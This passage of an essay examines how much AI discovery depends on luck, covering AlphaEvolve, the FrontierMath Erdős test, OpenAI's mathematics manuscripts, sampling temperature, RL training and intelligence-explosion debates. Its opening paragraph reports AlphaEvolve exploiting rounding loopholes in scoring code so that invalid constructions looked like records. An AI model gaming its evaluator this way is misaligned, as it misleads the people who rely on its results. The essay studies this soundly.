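Their trial also showed how much the results depend on the evaluator. AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the scoring code, such as rounding errors that made an invalid construction look like a record. Trying more candidates also makes it more likely that the search will find such a loophole, so extra attempts are useful only if the evaluator is reliable.

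### Taking the loop apart

If selection and retention are as important as Sutton thinks, a system should do worse without them. Google DeepMind tested this on matrix multiplication and on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one version, the language model received the original program every time instead of the best ones so far. In others, the researchers removed the background information from the prompt or used only a small language model. All these versions did worse than the full system.

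*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and gives a more precise comparison. One of its tests is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A naive version of the system eventually matched the full one, but needed more than twice as many evaluations. With 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's result, by 2.9396 to 2.9379. AlphaEvolve remained ahead on two hexagon-packing problems.

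Outside knowledge can also help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) presents DeepEvolve, which searches for relevant research before it proposes a change. On a task about predicting the properties of molecules, the starting program scored 0.791. Without the research step, the system reached its best score, 0.797, in the first generation. With it, the score rose to 0.815 by the fifth generation. The system made larger gains when it had research to draw on, although its improvements tended to come in sudden jumps that make the process look like luck.

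*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) casts doubt on how much the evolutionary methods contribute. It compares well-known systems with two much simpler methods. On mathematical bounds, the simple and complex methods performed about equally well when they had the same search space, and all of them did better with a larger one. People usually define that space when they decide what kind of program the system should write, so some of the credit for such discoveries belongs to them.

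These results conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind compared its system with weakened versions of the same system, and a good simple method might also beat those versions. A language model, unlike blind mutation, may find a good program in a few attempts, so keeping good programs to build on would add less.

The same comparison found that when these systems design AI agents, the designs' test scores vary a lot from one run to the next, and all the automated methods ended up with worse designs than a simple majority vote. This can happen because a system may pick a design that scored well on the test by chance. For example, if 20 equally good designs each solve half of all tasks, and each takes a test of 25 tasks, the best score will average nearly 70 per cent. A system that keeps the top scorer has learned nothing about the design, and the problem gets worse as the scores vary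 more.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Until 2026, it was hard to judge how often AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of the list of Erdős's problems had missed. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved several famous problems themselves. Quanta Magazine describes one solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. But companies said little about their failures, so nobody could tell how many attempts each result took.

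Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a fairer test in September. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the list of Erdős's problems, to choose the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open. He chose 68 conjectures. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture and was limited to $300 and 72 hours. Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the others solved none.

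Epoch AI then gave the same model more attempts, often with larger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report the results across all attempts:

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
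| No. 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the overall rate of 14 in 192 would put that chance at about 7 per cent. The six successes in a row on one conjecture would then have had a probability of less than one in six million. So the outcome depended mainly on the conjecture and the model's abilities, and much less on which attempt it was.

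Chance mattered more for conjectures at the edge of the model's ability. If GPT-6 Astra has a one-in-three chance of proving number 548, a single attempt will probably fail, but three independent attempts will succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time. Three attempts at any other conjecture with the same odds will all fail about 30 per cent of the time, so a few of the 56 may have been within the model's reach. These estimates are rough because there were few attempts and they differed in budget and set-up.

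More attempts were also expensive. GPT-6 Astra had disproved conjecture number 1 during the original test, but Epoch AI did not count it because the attempt cost $405. The further attempts therefore resolved only two new conjectures, while total spending rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, and that many of these solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model and were published together. GPT-6 Astra had failed at least once on each of the 12 that were new. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's model did not have to keep to Epoch AI's budget or write every proof in Lean, but it suggests that a better searcher can achieve more than many further attempts by the old one.

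After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of number 74 contain three different arguments, and that the four proofs of number 126 also contain three. The model's random word choices changed which argument it found, but it succeeded on these conjectures every time.

Problem 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. The task is to choose *n* whole numbers so that no two selections from them have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 in the first example and 7/16 in the second, and the best earlier construction reached about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra used linear algebra to show that the fraction can be made as small as anyone likes, though the sets may be enormous.

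Solving an old problem does not always require a radically new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change in known methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a radically new idea. In Boden's terms, the solution may combine or explore familiar ideas.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, that included solutions to many of Bloom's 68 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

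The model's true success rate could differ from 9 per cent (372 divided by 4,000), because a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out those it thought unimportant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Others could estimate how much luck was involved if they had that list and the number of attempts at each problem.

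Checking is far from complete. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing OpenAI's description of the release, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had undermined two others, and it revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some serious errors among the proofs that Lean has not checked.

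Even a valid Lean proof may not prove what the manuscript claims. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from the release in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional structure but the Lean version omits this condition, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found a similar mismatch between the Lean code and the written proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Hansen still thinks the code proves the result, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

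When there is no Lean proof, people or other AI systems have to look for mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. Similar models may share weaknesses, so several checks by them are worth less than the same number of independent checks.

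An unreliable checker lets through more false results when a system attempts thousands of problems. Suppose a model correctly solves 400 problems out of 4,000 and writes a convincing but false proof for each of the others. A checker that misses only 2 per cent of false proofs would accept 72 of them, so about 15 per cent of the accepted results would be wrong. A large number of published solutions is therefore weak evidence of ability until someone has checked them.

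### What a fixed seed could replace

None of these systems needs true randomness. With a fixed random seed, AlphaZero could draw the same noise and AlphaEvolve could select the same programs every time, although large computer systems do not always repeat a calculation exactly. AlphaZero could probably do without random noise if its designers gave it a long, varied list of opening positions and a schedule for trying neglected moves. AlphaEvolve could go through its database in a fixed order.

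The attempts do need to differ from one another. If Epoch AI had used the same seed, budget and instructions for all three attempts at number 548, it would have paid for the same attempt three times. It could instead have used three different seeds, or told one copy of the model to look for a counterexample, another to start with small cases and a third to adapt a proof from a related field. Varying the instructions replaces random differences with chosen ones, and it should work better if whoever writes them knows something about the problem.

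But whatever seed or instructions Epoch AI chose, it could not have known in advance which attempt would succeed. The woman with the suitcase needed the same kind of luck when she tried her grandparents' wedding year. Still, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge guided its attempts. It had a reasonable chance of success on a few of the conjectures, was nearly certain to succeed on two, and apparently had very little chance on most of the rest.

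All the evidence so far also comes from problems with a stated goal, such as winning a game, raising a score or settling a conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding them is harder in much of mathematics. An unknown unknown in Kruel's sense has no conjecture to settle. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own questions, because a few are so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a record of which questions the model considered and which it dropped would be better evidence about unknown unknowns than the proofs.

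## Where does a language model's variety come from?

GPT-6 Astra found several different proofs of the same Erdős conjecture, although its training had not changed between attempts. Some of that variety comes from the way language models write. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

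### One word at a time

A setting called *temperature* controls how evenly the formula spreads the probability. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / [exp(*z*₁/*T*) + exp(*z*₂/*T*) + exp(*z*₃/*T*) + …],

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only three words can follow: "mat" with a score of 2, "sofa" with 1 and "moon" with 0.

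| Temperature | "mat" | "sofa" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

To choose at a temperature of 1, the program draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. "Mat" covers the range up to 0.665 and "sofa" the range from 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.7 produces "sofa".

A higher temperature shifts probability from likely words to unlikely ones, but it doesn't change their ranking or add information about which unlikely words would be good. At an extremely high temperature, all words become about equally likely, and sampling becomes blind variation.

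At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the highest-scoring token every time instead. Programmers call this *greedy decoding*. The same prompt then leads to the same first token, which leads to the same second token, and so on through the whole answer. The answer can still vary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it usually gets 0, but if it adds the 0.1 last, it gets 0.1. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from one request to the next, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores highest.

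*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Max Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the temperature, often described as a creativity setting, made a Llama 2 model's stories only slightly more novel. The link with incoherence was stronger. One reason may be that temperature affects every word, including those where only one choice makes sense. If each word of a 200-word text has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling it, the whole text has only a 13 per cent chance of escaping damage. This fits Sutton's complaint about generative AI. According to The Decoder, he compares its output to the research paper in an old joke, whose good parts are not new and whose new parts are not good.

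### Ten random letters

To write the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer has to think of the punchline first, because only "sneakers" connects spies with shoes. A model that draws its words at random one after another may write "spies" before it has a word that connects spies with shoes. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, built four small tasks that require this kind of planning.

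One task uses an invented family network with five parents, each of whom has 500 children. The model never sees the network. It learns from 50,000 examples that each name two siblings and then their parent, and it must produce new examples of the same kind. The network contains more than 600,000 pairs of siblings, so most of them never appear in training. In another task, the model must find three points in a network that are all linked to one another. This resembles finding a feedback loop in ecology or economics, where one event encourages a second, the second a third, and the third the first. In the last two tasks, the model must produce a shuffled list of links that join up into a circle or a line. An answer to these two tasks counts as new only if it has a new arrangement, so changing the labels on an old one is not enough.

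The score is the share of outputs that follow the task's rule, do not appear in the training data and do not repeat one another. For example, suppose a model names eight pairs of siblings, each with a parent. Three are wrong, two appear in the training data and one is a duplicate, so the score is 2/8. Such scores are more objective than opinions about a poem, but they cover only combination and exploration in Boden's sense. Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately left out transformation.

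They then compared two places to add randomness. The usual place is the output, where temperature affects the choice of each token. Their alternative, *seed-conditioning*, adds it at the input:

1. During training, put ten random capital letters in front of each example. The letters have nothing to do with its content.
2. When the model has to produce something new, give it ten fresh letters.
3. Let it continue with greedy decoding, so that nothing after the prefix is random.

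With Gemma, a model with two billion *parameters* (the numbers that training adjusts), seed-conditioning gave the highest scores, and longer prefixes worked better than short ones. Without a prefix, Gemma scored close to zero even when it drew its tokens at random, apparently because it kept repeating one original answer. GPT-2, a much smaller model, also produced varied and original answers with greedy decoding when given a random prefix. But in two of the tasks, the prefix's advantage over temperature depended on a common setting that restricts each draw to the 50 most likely tokens.

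Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't know why a prefix of meaningless letters helps. They suggest that it lets the model settle on one idea before it starts to write, instead of having to calculate, at each word, a mixture of probabilities for all the ideas it might express. The method requires special training, it did not help a different type of model that refines a whole text at once, and nobody knows how well it works on realistic writing.

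Still, the experiment shows that a language model's attempts can vary without randomness in how it chooses words, because the input can vary instead. There are about 141 trillion possible prefixes of ten capital letters, and they need not be truly random. The input can also vary by including different useful information, as when AlphaEvolve gives its language model different earlier programs.

The way a model learns also limits what noise can achieve. Most language models learn to predict the next token from the correct tokens before it. In the sibling task this creates a shortcut, because a model given both children can easily predict their parent. It therefore never learns to choose the parent first. A model that did would need to learn only 5 × 500 = 2,500 parent-child links, but without that step it has to learn which child can follow which other child, about 5 × 500², or 1.25 million,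 combinations. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained Gemma to predict several tokens at once, its scores on the two network tasks rose almost fivefold, and it repeated far fewer training examples.

### New solutions or likelier ones?

After their initial training, many language models go through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The method improves scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough luck.

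To find out, they use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance *p* of success, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. In the following invented example, training improves the result for one attempt but damages the result for many:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
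|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96.2% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models, called *base models*, overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another training run, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

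A base model might score well over many attempts by guessing the final number, so Yue and colleagues also read its reasoning. One test had 25 hard problems that the base model solved in less than 5 per cent of its attempts, and it reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap between them. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

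The likely reason is that this kind of training can reinforce only what the model happens to try. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts in each round of training. All eight will fail about 92 per cent of the time, and if every attempt gets the same mark, comparing them teaches the model nothing. With 32 attempts, all will still fail about 72 per cent of the time. Training on other problems may also make the rare successful approach rarer.

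Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the base model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the base model already handled well, the range shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found. But even 256 failures in a row don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 8 per cent of the time.

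Work from 2026 has not ended the dispute. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines 3,000 problems and finds that the losses are mainly on those the base model rarely solves. It preserved the rare solutions by training normally on problems with enough correct attempts and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if it follows a curriculum. This is plausible, because a model can practise the steps of a hard problem separately. If a proof needs two steps and the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding each, it will find both only once in a million attempts. If it practises the first step until it succeeds half the time, the chance for the whole proof rises to one in 2,000, which gives ordinary training some correct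 attempts to reinforce.

The two sides also disagree more in their wording than in their findings. A language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in a sense no training could produce a solution that was absent before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer, so they count only solutions that turn up within a realistic number of attempts. The number of attempts is what matters for a question about luck. If training raises a model's chance of finding a solution from 1 to 50 per cent, the model needs two attempts on average instead of 100, whether or not anyone calls the solution new. In Yudkowsky's terms, training has moved the solution up the search ordering. Other solutions may move down as a result, and those could include ones that nobody has thought to reward.

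### Many attempts, few ideas

Pass@*k* is useful only if the attempts differ, and language models repeat themselves more than their probabilities might suggest. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic. Only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Yet experts rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of other researchers. So a model's ideas can seem original individually even when few of them are distinct.

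Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. If each of the 25 models had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the right idea, at least one would find it about 93 per cent of the time, but if they all have the same idea, the chance stays at one in ten.

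Part of the explanation is that companies train their models on much the same text. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2026), Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues also point to how companies adjust their models to produce answers that people prefer, since people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. They suggest asking the model for several answers at once, with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. Unlike separate requests, a list also lets the model read the answers it has already written, like the explorer with the notebook, so it can produce different answers even with greedy decoding.

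### Inventors who have never heard of a toothbrush

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search, have since tried to get variety from ignorance. Knowledge can mislead a searcher, as it misled Wegener's critics, and outsiders sometimes do well. On InnoCentive, a website that offered rewards for solving scientific problems, people were more likely to succeed if their field was further from the problem, according to a 2010 study by Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani. But people choose which problems to attempt, so an outsider who submits a solution may already have had a promising idea.

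D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, a preprint from the company Lila Sciences, removed knowledge of one topic at a time from language models and asked them to invent something in that field. The topics were dental hygiene, vaccination, neuroevolution (evolving neural networks) and backpropagation (the standard way to calculate how a neural network should change during training). They used two methods:

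- **Training from scratch.** A filter discarded every training text that mentioned the topic, using a list of terms such as "toothbrush" and "dental floss". Training a new model is expensive, so they did this only with models of one billion parameters.
- **Forgetting.** They took a model of seven billion parameters that had already read about the topic, then continued its later training on filtered examples for longer than usual, until it did badly on questions about the topic.

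For comparison, D'Ambrosio and colleagues prompted the same kind of model with its knowledge intact, either directly or with an instruction to pretend it had never heard of the topic. Each version produced 32 ideas for each of three requests. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then acted as a mentor and developed every idea into a practical proposal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, usefulness and feasibility, before and after Gemini developed them. The researchers also measured how far the ideas differed in wording and meaning from those of the ordinary model.

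When asked for a way to clean teeth, the small ordinary model suggested a floss holder or a toothbrush with Bluetooth. The version trained without text about dental care suggested a mouth-cleaning drone and a "tongue stone" pushed around the mouth with the tongue. Its ideas scored higher for novelty but lower for feasibility, and the mentor's revisions eliminated the difference in feasibility. Telling a model to pretend it knew nothing worked much less well, and the model did not always follow the instruction.

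The method failed when the topic was too hard for the model. Making a one-billion-parameter model forget neuroevolution made no difference, because the ordinary version already knew little about it and all versions gave generic advice. Nautilus mentions this failure, but the larger models did gain from forgetting neuroevolution, vaccination and dental hygiene. Forgetting backpropagation made their ideas measurably different from the ordinary model's, but the ideas scored no better.

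The scoring is a weak point. The judge's instructions allow at most three points for novelty if an idea matches a well-known technique, and they list autonomous systems that navigate as an example of an idea worth eight. A drone in the mouth therefore scores higher than a water flosser, regardless of which cleans teeth better. Nobody built any of the inventions. In a follow-up study by Si and colleagues, researchers carried out ideas from people and from a language model, and the ratings of the model's ideas fell more than those of the human ideas.

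It is also unclear how much the ignorant model contributed. One of the larger models, asked about neural networks, seems to have taken "architecture" to mean the design of buildings, and proposed harmonizing it with the frequencies of the universe. Gemini, the mentor, turned this into a network whose parts oscillate in time with one another. The useful content came from Gemini, and the first idea may have served as little more than a random prompt. D'Ambrosio and colleagues compared only proposals that began with a small model's idea, so their results don't show what Gemini would have invented alone or from a few random dictionary words.

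Removing knowledge could also provide a direct test of discovery, because a model that invents an algorithm it has never read about can't have copied it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tries this by making models unlearn known algorithms, but cautions that such a model may not be equivalent to one trained without them. D'Ambrosio and colleagues likewise found that their forgetful models still mentioned common items from the field. Filtering the training data gives a cleaner test, but the models small enough to make it affordable have so far struggled with topics more technical than everyday tasks like brushing teeth.

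## Would a superintelligence depend less on luck?

People who say that a superintelligence would not depend on luck may mean any of three things:

- It would need no random numbers.
- It would need no trials whose outcome it cannot foresee.
- Luck would not limit its progress in practice.

Yudkowsky is mostly right that a searcher who understands a problem well enough can do without random numbers. Randomness does help in outwitting an opponent or running a fair drug trial, but even there a pseudo-random procedure with a secret seed would be enough.

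*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined a being that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, so that nothing was uncertain to it, including the future. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a machine to know this much. He expects a self-improving AI to search through many designs, though far fewer than natural selection did.

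A good searcher often prefers trials whose results it can't foresee. Suppose the suitcase had an electronic lock that revealed whether the code was higher or lower than any number the woman entered. She could enter the middle remaining code each time and would know the right one after at most 14 answers, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which is more than the number of possible codes. She couldn't foresee the answers, but she wouldn't need luck, because either answer would rule out about half the remaining codes. If she were already 99 per cent sure of an answer, asking the question would give her only about 0.08 bits of information on average, instead of the 1 bit she would get if both answers were equally likely.

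The serious disagreement is about whether luck would limit progress in practice. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) cites Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as arguing that a fast leap in intelligence is possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines an AI that rewrites its own software until it can predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within three days, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and faster computers.

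Kruel and the technology writer Kevin Kelly doubt that progress could be so quick. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel lists five of Kelly's objections on his website, The Intrinsic Perspective. The most relevant is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. This is true, since a discovery may also take money, materials and time. Hoel adds, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, that no mind could be best at every problem, just as no animal could be the fittest in every environment. A reader replied that people are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The speed of light also limits every machine, but a machine far slower than light can still be very fast by human standards.

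### The searchlight in numbers

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel calls intelligence "merely an effective searchlight for unknown unknowns". A more intelligent system can search further, but the next discovery may also be further away. An intelligence explosion would require the system's reach to grow faster than the distance between discoveries, and Kruel sees no reason to assume that it would.

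Suppose each discovery makes the searcher *g* times as likely to succeed per trial on any given problem, while the next problem is *h* times as hard. The average number of trials then changes by a factor of *h*/*g*. If the first discovery takes 1,000 trials, the later ones depend heavily on this ratio:

| *g* | *h* | Trials for the 4th discovery | Trials for the 10th discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
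| 4 | 2 | 125 | about 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 8,000 | 512,000 |

If the first discovery takes 1,000 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of discoveries will take less than 2,000 days in total. The halving can't continue forever, because every discovery takes at least one trial. But discoveries will speed up for a while if the searcher improves even slightly faster than they get harder, and will slow down if it improves more slowly.

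The waiting time also depends on how many trials the searcher can make in a day. If that number is multiplied by *s*, the wait is multiplied by *h*/(*g* × *s*). According to Sotala, Bostrom distinguishes a *speed* superintelligence, which thinks faster than people, a *collective* one, which consists of many smaller minds, and a *quality* one, which is vastly smarter. Speed and numbers mainly raise *s*, while quality raises *g*. Even if Kruel is right that discoveries get harder to reach faster than intelligence extends the searcher's reach, progress could keep its pace. With *h* = 4 and *g* = 2, doubling the trials per day would keep the wait the same.

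The formula breaks down if the searcher's rules exclude the answer, because the chance of success is then zero, and multiplying it by *g* still gives zero. This is Boden's radically original case, in which the searcher first has to change the rules.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from Kruel's point about unknown unknowns. Some undiscovered possibilities would be very good and others very bad, but a rational searcher will use only the good ones, so not knowing what exists should raise our estimate of what a superintelligence could do. If two unknown technologies are each as likely to make a million dollars as to lose a million, someone who had to adopt both would gain nothing on average. Someone who could examine them first would find at least one worth adopting three times out of four, and would otherwise reject both and lose nothing.

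This works only for technologies the searcher has already found, and Kruel objects that finding them takes luck. Yudkowsky also admits that the appeal to unknown gains looks impossible to refute, which he considers a fault. He doesn't know how people in a world without such gains could find that out.

### When improvements lead to further improvements

Yudkowsky uses a pile of uranium to illustrate the feedback between improvements, though he doesn't offer it as an argument by analogy. A neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 per cent of the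 neutrons were delayed. Without delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average.

For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

| Return on each improvement | His name for the result | The argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Most search spaces are exponentially large, so the easy discoveries run out and each gain costs far more than the last. |
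| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. |
| Well above 1 | Intelligence explosion | People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their brains, but an AI could. |

In the fizzle scenario, the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3 (using logarithms to base 10), reinvesting the gain gives 1,003 units, which yield 3.0013. Further rounds add almost nothing. Kruel expects something like this. He suggests that if each gain in intelligence takes more resources than it is worth, a rational AI will stop improving its mind and use its resources for something else, such as better sensors.

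Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a large gain in ability did not require an exponentially larger brain. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. It also relies on a single line of descent, our own, and if intelligence stalled on other planets, no one there could make the comparison.

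Evolution also bears on Kruel's view that major gains in intelligence require unknown unknowns. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, after trying an estimated 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, or perhaps far more if most planets with life never produce intelligence. So blind search can find such gains, but only with far more trials than any laboratory could run. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might succeed by making better guesses than evolution and more attempts than human programmers can. He also takes seriously the possibility that it would first need to be about as good at computer science as people are, pointing out that mice would probably do no better than chance at improving mice.

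### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the best-known data on whether discoveries are getting further apart. It compares research effort with results in several industries, products and firms, and finds that effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. For example, Moore's law says that the density of components on computer chips doubles about every two years, and each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

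If there were 22 doublings in that time, each took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before, since 1.14²² is roughly 18. In the searchlight analogy, *h*/*g* was about 1.14, even though later researchers could draw on better computers and everything their predecessors had learned. This supports Kruel's suspicion that discoveries recede faster than the light's reach grows.

But chip density kept doubling because companies employed more researchers. If AI systems can do this research, companies could add copies much faster than universities can train engineers. The researchers' brains also stayed the same, so the data don't include the gains in intelligence that an intelligence explosion depends on. If each doubling had also made researchers 14 per cent more productive, companies would not have needed more of them.

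Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions how Bloom and colleagues measure progress. They count a doubling as the same amount of progress whether it starts from a thousand components or a billion. Counting the components added would lead to the opposite conclusion. The last of 22 doublings adds about two million times as many components as the first, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each researcher adds over 100,000 times as many. Kruel's argument has the same problem, because he never defines the distance between two discoveries.

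In the discussion of *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, one reader pointed out that some universities now have more scientists than at any time in the nineteenth century, but nobody keeps producing ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. Another replied that society would not pay so many scientists if nothing important remained to discover. Salaries are weak evidence, though, since society might pay more scientists because each one discovers less.

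Progress in chips also gives reason to doubt that major gains often need unknown unknowns. Twenty-two doublings make a chip about four million times as dense. Some of the doublings may have depended on surprising discoveries, but a searcher who only made familiar devices a little smaller each time could still make a lot of progress.

### Flight and altruism

Kruel supports his low estimate of intelligence's advantage over evolution with two examples. One is flight, where he writes that aeroplanes are nowhere near as efficient or manoeuvrable as birds and insects. He concedes that a cargo Boeing 747 can take off at almost double its empty weight, while a harpy eagle can lift a little more than three-quarters of its own weight, but the eagle can snatch its load from a mountainside.

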